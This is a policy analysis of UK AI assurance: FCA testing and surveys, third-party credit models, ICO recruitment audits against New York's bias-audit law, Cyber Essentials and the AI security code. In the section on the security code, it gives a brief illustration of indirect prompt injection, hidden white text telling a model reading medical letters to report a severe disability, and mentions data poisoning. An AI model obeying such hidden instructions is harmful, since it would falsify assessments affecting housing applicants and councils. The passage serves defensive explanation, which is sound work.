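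The FCA chose Advai, so a firm cannot choose a more lenient tester as Gujarat's plants could. But the service offers tailored support rather than a certificate, and participants keep all their legal duties. The law firm A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025) explains that joining is voluntary and that the FCA selects among applicants. The participants are therefore probably more careful than average, and the FCA will learn less about the firms that concern it most.

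The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first three months of 2027. Until then, nobody outside the scheme can say whether the testing found serious faults or led any firm to drop a product. A useful evaluation would include the failures, since a list of successful launches would not show whether the testing made any difference.

### MPs ask for clarity

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for their "wait-and-see" approach, which it thought could expose customers and the financial system to serious harm. It also said unclear regulation had slowed AI adoption, according to Aveni's *The Mills Review findings* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI to financial firms. The Committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive guidance on AI by the end of the year.

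The regulators responded over the following months with explanations and further study, but no new AI rules. On 1 April the Bank and the PRA wrote to ministers defending principles that apply to every technology, and promised to report each year on AI-driven innovation (summarised in RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI*, 2026). The FCA had already asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030.

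*The Mills Review* (2026) concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound". It drew on 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing how senior managers are held accountable, but firms wanted to know how to comply as they automated more of their work. This fits with what they told the PRA, because a firm can oppose new rules and still find the old ones unclear. However, Mills had helped to build the Consumer Duty, and an independent reviewer might have questioned it harder.

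The review is more critical about the future. Mills describes a spectrum from using AI as a tool, to approving its actions one at a time, to watching it act within set limits. When an employee approves every loan, a senior manager can fairly easily show that they took reasonable steps. If software approves 10,000 loans overnight, the manager has to point to the limits, tests and alarms instead. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that clearer guidance on reasonable steps, together with AI assurance tools, could give firms more confidence here.

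Such guidance could do more for the assurance market than the government's earlier encouragement did, because an executive who faces a personal fine has a strong reason to buy an audit that the FCA would accept as careful. But if the FCA accepted any report with an auditor's name on it, executives would have just as strong a reason to buy a superficial audit.

Mills also recommended that the FCA reconsider which activities it regulates. About 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realise that they will not have the usual formal routes to compensation or redress. A chatbot that recommends an unsuitable pension may fall outside the FCA rules that a bank's adviser would break by making the same recommendation. Medical device law has a similar gap. The FCA will review the limits of its remit within three to six months of the July report, according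 to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, which contains examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision of firms and from AI Live Testing. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The publication met the Committee's deadline and gives firms something concrete to compare themselves with, but each firm still has to judge whether its own case is similar enough.

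The findings also weaken the claim that existing duties are sufficient, since firms already had these duties. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that more than 200 firms had failings and that lawyers expect the FCA to respond with tougher supervision and enforcement. A few well-explained penalties might clarify "reasonable steps" better than more guidance would.

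### What firms reported in the 2026 survey

The best recent evidence on how firms use AI comes from the fourth AI survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. They encouraged all firms to take part but did not require it, and the survey closed on 31 July (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026).

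DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results of the regulators' survey. Responses came from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 completed the full survey. The regulators said the results describe the firms that took part and warned against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and scope had changed.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
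|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of all reported AI systems that came from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of systems rated highly material that came from third parties | 35% | 53% |

"Highly material" is the firms' own rating of how much a system matters to them. In 2024 they had bought about the same share of their highly material systems from outside suppliers as of their AI systems in general. By 2026 the highly material ones were much more likely to come from outside. Some of the 18-point rise may be due to different firms answering, but it is large enough to take seriously.

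Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Only about two firms (2%) had agents that could start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement. So the hardest cases in the Mills Review are still rare.

The figures on monitoring are more worrying. While 94% of these firms had a company-wide AI policy, principles or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. Firms may do some of this under another name, and many are outside the scope of SS1/23. Still, writing a policy takes much less work than monitoring a model every week, and a regulator who asked only for the policy would overestimate how closely firms oversee their systems.

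### When the bank buys its model

The principles in SS1/23 work best when the same bank employs a model's developers and its validators. A validator who finds odd results for self-employed applicants can then ask the developers which past loans they used. If the bank bought the model, the vendor may treat that information as a trade secret.

In the survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external AI systems as a major constraint on using them. Around 140 firms had told the FCA in 2025 that it was a "challenge" to assess whether a supplier's use of AI fitted their own approach to risk, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The FCA published this finding but set no new expectations.

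A bank can still test a bought-in credit score without seeing how the model works. It can compare the scores with what borrowers later repaid, and would find the problem with self-employed applicants in much the same way. But if the vendor retrains the model without telling anyone, that evidence is out of date, and evidence about the new version may take a year to arrive. For a product without a clear right answer, such as an assistant that summarises customers' complaints, the bank would also have to pay people to judge the output.

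Holding the bank responsible is still worthwhile because it gives the bank a reason to demand better information and to refuse products it cannot test. Customers who are harmed can also complain to a British firm. The duty helps much less when the firm is a small building society, which has little more bargaining power over a large AI developer than a council does. If no supplier will provide the information it needs, the society must either accept the risk or go without the product.

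Shared suppliers create another problem that no single bank can see. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly turns down 2% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, about eight creditworthy applicants in a million will be turned down by all three. If all three use the same vendor's score and the same cut-off, the figure is 20,000. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so the difference might not show up in three sound validation reports. Mills recommended that the FCA monitor the whole system for patterns like this, using AI tools of its own.

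### Do critical third-party powers fill the gap?

Britain already has a way to regulate some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA can then set requirements for the services the company provides to financial firms and demand information about those services.

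This suits cloud computing well. In the survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. If one of them went down for two days, many banks might be unable to take payments, and no bank could have inspected the provider's backup arrangements as thoroughly as a regulator could. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warned that advances in AI were tying the financial system more closely together through common technologies and providers.

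The regime is much less useful for dealing with a faulty credit score, because it is mainly about resilience, meaning whether important services keep running and recover quickly. A model that runs without interruption but treats self-employed people unfairly would raise no concern on that measure. Its vendor might also be too small to designate. If the vendor supplied a dozen building societies, its mistakes could affect tens of thousands of applicants without threatening the financial system.

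Developers of general-purpose models are more likely to be designated, because many firms could come to depend on a single developer. Designation would let regulators ask how the developer announces new versions and how long it keeps old ones available. Both matter to a bank that has to repeat its tests after every change. The regulators would still need other powers, or the developer's cooperation, to judge whether the model gave good financial advice.

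The FCA and the PRA could reach smaller vendors through their buyers, by telling firms not to use a bought-in model for important decisions unless the contract promises notice of changes, test results for different groups of customers, and enough access to repeat the tests. A vendor can easily refuse one building society, but would find it harder to refuse every regulated lender in the country. In *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the trade body TheCityUK reports that some members would welcome guidance with worked examples for cases that involve unregulated technology suppliers, while others want clarification only where there is evidence of a problem. Minimum contract terms would go further than either group asked. They could also leave small lenders with fewer products if vendors left the British market rather than accept the terms.

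## Recruitment software: British audits by consent and New York's audit law

No British regulator covers hiring as an industry. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants therefore has no equivalent of the two financial regulators that a bank must answer to when it buys a credit score. As with the housing software, the data protection regulator (the ICO) and the equality regulator each cover only part of the problem. New York City, by contrast, has since July 2023 required employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year and to publish the results.

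### What the ICO found

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the ICO audited companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools. Some of the tools search for candidates or score CVs, and others assess recorded interviews or how applicants play specially designed computer games. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports 296 recommendations but not the number of companies audited, which the ICO's press notice (2024) gives only as "several".

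The auditors read policies and technical documents and interviewed staff. This was mostly what the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum calls a governance audit. Such an audit can reveal that a company never tested its product for bias, but not how biased the product is. The ICO published no measurements of bias in the products.

Many of the companies tested for accuracy and bias and acted on what they found. But the ICO found tools that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, traits such as sex and race on which the Equality Act forbids discrimination. Other tools guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, often from a name alone. One provider had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test and relied on it being "at least better than random".

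Several companies had built databases of potential candidates from public profiles on job sites and social media, and intended to keep the data indefinitely. One promised to delete profiles after a year but restarted the one-year period whenever it updated a profile, so it never deleted most of them.

As in the housing example, it was hard to tell who was responsible. One company's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiter's policy for details, and the recruiter's policy referred them back to the company's. Some suppliers said they only processed data on the recruiter's instructions, a role with lighter legal duties, when they were deciding how to use the data themselves.

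One case shows how a third-party check can give employers false reassurance. A company had used an outside organisation to test its search tool for bias, but only on artificial data. Meanwhile, the company guessed real candidates' gender and ethnicity and let recruiters filter by them.

The ICO left out tools that use generative AI, so its findings are a poor guide to many of the newest hiring products.

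### Audits by consent

The ICO carried out these audits with the companies' agreement. Section 129 of the Data Protection Act, in *Part 5 The Information Commissioner* (2018), lets the ICO assess whether a consenting organisation follows good practice. The ICO must tell the organisation the result, but any recommendations it makes are not binding.

Many of the recommendations, however, are based on legal duties. According to the UK government's *ICO and Redress*, the ICO can act without consent to demand evidence and access to premises, order a company to change its practices, and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that ignored a recommendation would risk the ICO using these powers.

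The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the other 3% in part, but accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it. The ICO told the press it had followed up and confirmed that the companies had implemented its recommended actions. But the full report describes follow-up only with certain companies that had serious problems outstanding, and confirms that they had done work "towards implementing" the changes. One audited company said in the press notice that it was still working on them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 296 changes the companies made.

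Buyers cannot tell which companies took part either. In response to a freedom of information request for the 42 advisory notes that accompanied the recommendations, the ICO (2024) removed everything that would identify a company, arguing that naming volunteers could make others less willing to cooperate. The argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean that an employer choosing between two hiring tools cannot find out whether either had the filter for protected characteristics. The audits probably improved some products without helping buyers recognise the good ones.

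The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, objects to this way of working altogether. Its *Alternative ICO Annual Report* (2024) argues that assurance work distracts the ICO from enforcing the law. The recruitment audits lend this some support, since the ICO found practices it thought were probably unlawful and announced no penalties with its report. But candidates rarely knew that companies were guessing their ethnicity or reusing their profiles, so few would have complained, and the ICO might never have looked into these practices if it had waited for complaints.

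### The split with equality law

Data protection law requires companies to process personal information fairly, which gives the ICO a reason to ask about bias. But discrimination falls under the Equality Act 2010, which protects people whether a human or a machine made the decision, as Personnel Today explains. The Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees that law. Rejected candidates can also enforce it by bringing a claim, even if they never worked for the employer, according to DavidsonMorris' *Recruitment Discrimination UK*. But they first have to suspect discrimination, which is as hard for them as it is for a rejected housing applicant.

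Neither regulator has given vendors a numerical test for bias. The ICO found that many vendors used the "four-fifths rule", under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*, by members of the barristers' chambers Cloisters, points out that this rule is American and is not how British law measures equality. A British tribunal would ask whether the employer's practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer can justify it. Passing or failing the four-fifths rule therefore does not settle whether a tool is lawful in Britain.

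The vendors presumably wanted a number to aim for, and this one was available. If a government declines to set a threshold, companies may adopt one written for a different legal system.

DSIT published a guide, *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, in March 2024, while the ICO's audits were still under way. It warned that hiring algorithms can learn to imitate human bias and can shut out people who struggle with digital services. It explained how employers could use assurance methods such as bias audits when they buy and run these tools. The guide was voluntary and did not specify how much bias is acceptable.

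### Employers who think a person decides

The ICO next looked at the employers. More than 30 spoke to it between March 2025 and January 2026, again voluntarily. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* says this was not an audit or an investigation.

Shortly afterwards, on 5 February 2026, a change in the law gave employers more freedom to let software make significant decisions on its own, provided they add safeguards such as a right to challenge the result, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's guide *Recruitment Rewired* (2026). The older, tighter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

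The ICO's main finding was that many employers were probably letting software decide without realising it, as they thought of a score as advice to a recruiter. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. A recruiter who spent two minutes on each application would need about nine working weeks. If the recruiter saves time by rejecting everyone below a certain score and reading only the rest, the software has made the decision for everyone rejected.

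Employers who believed a person was making the decisions had not put the legal safeguards in place, and many had not told candidates enough about how the software worked. A few regularly checked their results for bias, but many had not fully assessed whether the results were fair.

The ICO wrote to the employers that seemed to be in this position and set each a date for improvements. Sixteen agreed to act, according to the ICO's *Next steps*. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code was still unfinished in October 2026, when the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents to help write it (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The code could specify how much human involvement is enough, which the 2026 findings suggest employers badly need to know.

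### New York's compulsory audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and the rules that followed bar an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool.

The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, and the city does not license auditors.

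| Question | The ICO's recruitment audits | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Parliament sets general duties and the ICO adds guidance | The city council sets the duty and a city agency defines the calculation |
| Who checks against it? | The ICO, if the company agrees | An independent auditor |
| Who checks the checkers? | Nobody reviews each audit, though the ICO answers to Parliament | Nobody licenses auditors, though the agency can review published results |
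| Who pays? | The ICO | The employer or the vendor |
| What happens to those who ignore it? | The ICO can order changes and impose large fines | The agency can seek penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones |

### The impact ratio

Under the city's rules, the auditor must calculate an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women for interview, the rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

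The law requires the employer to publish this figure but sets no pass mark. If a tool's ratio is 0.75, the employer can keep using it under the law, although the tool fails the four-fifths rule and the employer could be breaking other laws against discrimination. The law's approach resembles CDEI's 2021 plan for common measures of bias without a standard limit.

A sensible pass mark would take the number of candidates into account, which a fixed ratio of 0.8 does not. If the tool had selected 26 women instead of 24, the ratio would have been 0.81. With so few candidates, a gap of ten percentage points or more would appear by chance about one time in six, even if the tool treated men and women alike. With ten times as many candidates, it would almost never appear by chance.

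The ratio can also make a tool look fairer than it is. A tool that lets through 95% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of about 0.95, but it rejects women twice as often as men.

Poor data can also distort an audit. Suppose an auditor guesses candidates' gender from their names and gets one in five wrong in each group. In the original example, the group labelled "women" would contain 20 men and the group labelled "men" would contain 16 women. The measured rates would move towards each other, to about 32% and 38%, and the ratio would rise from 0.75 to about 0.84, so the tool would seem to pass the four-fifths rule. The ICO's objection to guessing gender and ethnicity is therefore about accuracy as well as privacy.

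The audit calculation misses some faults. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tried an AI interview app and answered every question in German. The app gave the reporter 6 out of 9 for competence in English. An impact ratio would not reveal this, because a tool that measures nothing useful can still select every group at the same rate. Consumer Reports also mentions a tutoring company that settled a claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. New York's audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

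A law that specifies one calculation makes audits easier to compare, and any competent auditor with the same data should get the same answer. But it gives employers little reason to pay for anything beyond that calculation. The city could have required auditors to test whether the tool predicts good performance at work, but that is much harder, and the answer would differ from job to job.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

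About six months after enforcement began, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying. In *Null Compliance*, they report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with published audits (about 5%) and 13 with notices to candidates (about 3%).

The study could not establish that employers were disobeying the law en masse, although it looks that way. An employer that uses no such tool has nothing to publish. Others may use hiring software but conclude that the law does not cover it. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. The law would not cover an employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight, and outsiders cannot see how an employer weighs them.

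Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. The students would have seen the same websites in both cases, so they could not have worked out the compliance rate from them.

The narrow scope was partly a political choice. *New York City AI Law*, published by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that the law's scope changed late in drafting. It quotes Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, calling the law "absolutely toothless" because employers have so much discretion. The law may still have had some effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers retreating from these tools. That could protect applicants from bad software, but could also deprive them of software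 fairer than the recruiters who replaced it.

British employers similarly decide for themselves whether a recruiter or the software is making the choice. In both places, an employer can avoid the stricter rules by overstating the human's part in the decision. A fairly cheap remedy would be to require every large employer to publish a signed statement of which hiring tools it uses and what it does with their scores, even if it uses none. Failing to publish would then be a breach, and an investigator could compare the statement with the employer's records.

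### Auditors who cannot get the data

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York's scheme. They concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. The law left key terms unclear, including what makes an auditor independent, so auditors, vendors and employers decided among themselves much of what it meant in practice. The interviewees disagreed about who was a legitimate auditor, and auditors had trouble getting the data they needed.

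Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each problem is, but it is easy to see why auditors have difficulty with data. The vendor may hold the scores while the employer knows whom it interviewed and hired. Candidates may decline to state their race or sex. An auditor who relies on both companies' goodwill may have to accept whatever data they provide.

New York City lets employers rely, under some conditions, on an audit that combines data from several users of the same tool. This helps small employers, who may have too little data for a meaningful audit of their own, but it can hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose one employer's version of the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while another's selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.6 for the group it disadvantages. In the combined data, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and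 80 of 200 women, which gives an impact ratio of 1.0.

The ICO learned more than New York's auditors about the companies it audited, because their staff answered questions and handed over design documents. It told the public very little about any particular product. New York publishes figures for named employers, but the auditors who produced them may never have seen how the tool works.

### An enforcer that missed most of the problems

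The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. The review described enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies that the department had also reviewed and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The breaches were unproven, but a difference this large suggests that the department's reviews were superficial. The department struggled most where employers had disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's statement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The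 statement adds that applicants often do not know when AI has screened them, which makes complaints a poor way to find offenders.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the review also criticised the department's record-keeping and its checks of published bias audits. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

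The penalties can add up, because each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000. But if it had a one in 17 chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be about $2,600, which may well be less than the price of an audit. An employer with a poor impact ratio has another reason to stay silent, since publishing the ratio could give a rejected candidate's lawyer evidence.

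Britain has nearly the opposite problem. The ICO can demand evidence and impose fines that would worry a large company, but no British law requires a private employer to commission a bias audit, so there may be no test results to demand. A compulsory audit would probably work better in Britain than it has in New York if the ICO had the staff to repeat some of the calculations itself. The ICO and the equality regulator would first have to agree on what to measure and who would act on a bad result.

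## Standards the British government wrote itself

New York's city council required employers to buy a bias test, and a city agency defined the calculation. British officials have also written standards but have rarely required private companies to follow them. Cyber Essentials, which began in 2014, is a certificate for basic cyber security. It isn't about AI, but officials later borrowed from it. The AI Cyber Security Code of Practice (2025) is about protecting AI systems from attack. AI Management Essentials was a draft questionnaire on how companies manage AI. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use.

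| Question | Cyber Essentials | AI security code | AI Management Essentials (draft) | Transparency standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security | DSIT and the NCSC, then a European standards body | DSIT | Central government |
| Who checks against it? | A private certification body | The company, or a tester it hires | The company | The public body that uses the algorithm |
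| Who checks the checkers? | IASME, a private company that runs the scheme for the government | Nobody in particular | Nobody | Nobody outside government |
| Who pays? | The applicant | The company | The company | The public body |
| What happens to those who ignore it? | They cannot win some public contracts | Nothing | Nothing, though DSIT considered shutting them out of government AI contracts | No fine, but MPs may criticise them |

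### Five controls and a certificate

An organisation that wants a Cyber Essentials certificate needs five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) describes two levels. At the basic level, the organisation answers questions about its own systems and an outside assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus covers the same controls, but the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's equipment. Certificates last a year.

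Suppose the housing vendor applies. It has to install critical security updates within 14 days, so a Plus assessor can scan some of its laptops and count the missing updates. A second assessor who scanned the same laptops that afternoon should get the same count, but few questions about AI have such clear answers.

By 2024 the scheme had helped to create a private industry of over 340 certification bodies and more than 900 assessors, at what DSIT calls minimal cost to the government. CDEI wanted a similar industry for AI, but did not propose a government standard for it to work from.

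Most businesses still don't have the certificate. Only around 35,000 organisations had one, according to 2025 figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*. SecureWorld's *UK Survey Shows Gap Between Perceived Security, Operational Resilience* reports that 17% of businesses in the government's latest survey of cyber security breaches had heard of the scheme. A software executive quoted by IT Brief UK cited the same survey as showing that 5% of businesses say they adhere to it. Britain has roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, so 5% would be about 70,000, or twice the number of certified organisations. Some of these firms may follow the published advice without paying for a certificate. Others probably believe, wrongly, that they meet the controls.

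### Why fewer insurance claims are weak proof

There is good evidence that the five controls work. A 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, which DSIT cites, found that they dealt with 99% of the weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. But a certificate helps only if it leads firms to adopt controls they would otherwise lack.

DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse. On the whole, these organisations thought they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway. They may have been overconfident, since some of those interviewed later said that applying had exposed gaps they had not known about. The evaluators also found 53 organisations that held a certificate for ISO 27001, the best-known international standard for managing information security, but not for Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some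 of the five controls.

Officials prefer to cite insurance data. In NCSC figures for 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister's speech from October 2024, cites a figure of 92% as proof that the scheme works.

Fewer claims among certified firms would not prove that the certificate works, because organisations choose whether to apply, and careful ones are more likely to. Suppose, using invented figures, that the certificate has no effect and that each year 0.5% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms make a claim. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of uncertified firms are, then 0.725% of certified firms and 3.65% of uncertified firms will claim. Certified firms would be 80% less likely to claim, even though the certificate made no difference.

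I doubt the scheme is worthless. The example only works if certified firms are very different from the rest, and the controls stop common attacks. But we can't tell from the insurance figures how much of the gap is due to the scheme.

Better evidence would come from firms that did not volunteer. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a large wealth management company that asked its network of over 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and then saw about 80% fewer security incidents. The company asked careful and careless businesses alike, so self-selection is less of a problem. However, it had no comparison group, and a company this worried about security may also have tightened it in other ways. The government could get a much clearer answer by offering free certification to a random half of a few thousand small firms and comparing the two halves' claims two years later.

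### Buyers who insist on a certificate

In DSIT's survey, 35% of organisations said they got their first certificate mainly because government contracts required it, which was the most common main reason. Central government has required Cyber Essentials for some contracts since 2014, mainly where a supplier handles personal information or provides certain IT services. The Ministry of Defence has gone further by asking all its industry partners to obtain a defence certification that includes Cyber Essentials by 31 December 2026, according to Defence Digital's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026).

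This works because the basic certificate costs a few hundred pounds, which is very little compared with the value of most public contracts. Requiring the £50,000 audit from the earlier example could wipe out a small vendor's profit on the whole contract. Purchasing rules also reach only firms that want public work, and those firms' suppliers if the firms pass the requirement on. About 15% of the surveyed organisations required their suppliers to have the certificate.

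Ministers have asked large companies to do the same. In July 2026 the government launched the Cyber Resilience Pledge, whose signatories promise to take a "risk-based approach" to requiring Cyber Essentials from their suppliers. Eight months earlier, ministers had written to the chair and chief executive of each of Britain's 350 largest listed companies. Fewer than 15 of those companies had signed by the launch, according to The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms*. Of the 70 founding signatories, 20 were strategic suppliers to the government and so had a reason to please it.

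Requiring certification will also make the insurance figures harder to interpret. Suppose certification halves the claim rate of careless firms, from 5% to 2.5%. If contract rules raised the share of careless firms among certificate holders from 5% to 30%, the average claim rate among holders would rise from 0.6% to 1.1%. The scheme would appear less effective even though it was preventing more attacks.

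### A code for attacks on AI

AI systems have weaknesses that firewalls and updates do not fix. Suppose the housing software uses a language model to read applicants' medical letters. An applicant could add white text on a white background instructing the model to report a severe disability, which is called indirect prompt injection. Someone could also slip false records into the data the software learns from, which is called data poisoning.

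DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains 13 principles, which run from the design of a system to its disposal. Under the code, the housing vendor would have to do the following, among other things:

- keep an inventory of its AI assets, such as models and data, and how they connect
- record where it got any public training data, so that it can check later whether a known poisoning attack affected it
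- put every system through a security assessment before release
- analyse threats specific to AI, and tell the council about any it cannot resolve.

In the code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but a company can ignore both because the code is voluntary. Using independent security testers is only a recommendation.

DSIT loosened parts of the code after consulting on a draft. The draft required companies to review their staff training on AI security at least every six months, but the final version only requires them to do so "regularly". DSIT also removed a provision on red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) explains that some respondents found the testing provisions too prescriptive and that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. These changes make the code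 easier for a wide range of companies to follow but harder to audit. For example, auditors now have to judge what counts as "regularly" instead of checking for a review every six months.

### Why the code is voluntary

DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* lists stronger measures that officials considered. They put off regulation to understand the evidence better and build international agreement first. They thought industry should lead any certification scheme. They also dropped a proposed form on which developers would tell customers how they had secured a product, partly because it might create legal liability, though customers might see that as an advantage.

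Of the 116 respondents who answered the question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. A minority wanted compulsory requirements immediately. Others worried about a shortage of skilled staff, and DSIT pointed to its support for the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for the profession.

The case for international agreement is strong, because AI companies sell the same model in many countries. I find the commercial case less convincing. DSIT hoped that developers would use security to stand out from their competitors, but this works only if customers look for it. In a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 39% had no specific security requirements that they expected AI companies to build in, and another 33% were unsure. Customers like these will not reward a developer for following the code. Even customers who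 wanted to reward developers would struggle to tell which ones follow the code, because the government created no certificate for it.

### From a British code to a European standard

DSIT always meant the code to become an international standard. It took four steps.

1. In November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart published guidelines on secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed.
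2. DSIT turned the guidelines into a draft code, consulted on it from May to August 2024, and published the final version on 31 January 2025.
3. DSIT submitted the code to ETSI, one of the three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises. In April 2025 ETSI published it in adapted form as a technical specification, TS 104 223, after review by its own expert committee.
4. ETSI then consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. In January 2026 ETSI (2026) announced the result, a full European Standard called EN 304 223, which keeps the 13 principles.

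DSIT chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, the process is usually fast, and the standards are free. A council has to pay for ISO/IEC 42001 but not for EN 304 223.

The European Standard reached readers the government could not have reached with a British code. A French hospital has little reason to follow a British ministry's recommendations, but it may well require a European Standard in a contract. British developers can then follow one set of requirements at home and abroad. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says the standard can also support the cyber security provisions of the EU's AI Act, and that ETSI has mapped it to American and Singaporean guidance.

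In return, the government gave up final control of the text. ETSI has over 900 member organisations, including companies that the standard covers, and DSIT promised to update the British code to match the text ETSI agreed. If officials later wanted a firm rule on red teaming, they would have to persuade the committee or depart from the standard they had promoted. National standards bodies normally withdraw any national standard that conflicts with a European one.

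This trade-off seems good for security, because hardly anyone disagrees with the aim of keeping attackers from controlling the housing software. It would be much worse for a limit on the gap between ethnic groups' scores, where people disagree about values.

### Who uses the code?

The best figures on the code's uptake come from a survey of 50 companies that sell AI security services, reported in DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 92% of the firms knew the code and half referred to it when creating or selling services. That is quick progress for a document about a year old, but these firms profit from other companies' worries about security. The survey did not cover the developers the code is meant for, or measure whether any AI system had become harder to attack. DSIT said in 2024 that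 it intended to monitor both uptake and effectiveness.

When asked what would encourage them to offer more services, 70% of the AI security firms named greater demand from clients and 51% named legislation. The firms would profit from both, but their answers are consistent with the earlier survey, in which few customers knew what to ask for.

The code may yet become law. In 2018 the government published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras and doorbells. That code also led to an ETSI standard, and Parliament later made some basic security requirements for these products compulsory. An expert quoted in RUSI's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026) says British cyber policy often works this way, starting with a code and a voluntary pledge and moving to regulation if too few companies respond. If so, the voluntary period is mainly useful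 for learning which requirements companies can meet.

### The questionnaire that DSIT abandoned

In November 2024 DSIT published *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, which reported that only 44% of surveyed business leaders felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing regulations. In it, DSIT promised small firms an "AI Essentials Toolkit", and it published a draft of AI Management Essentials the same day.

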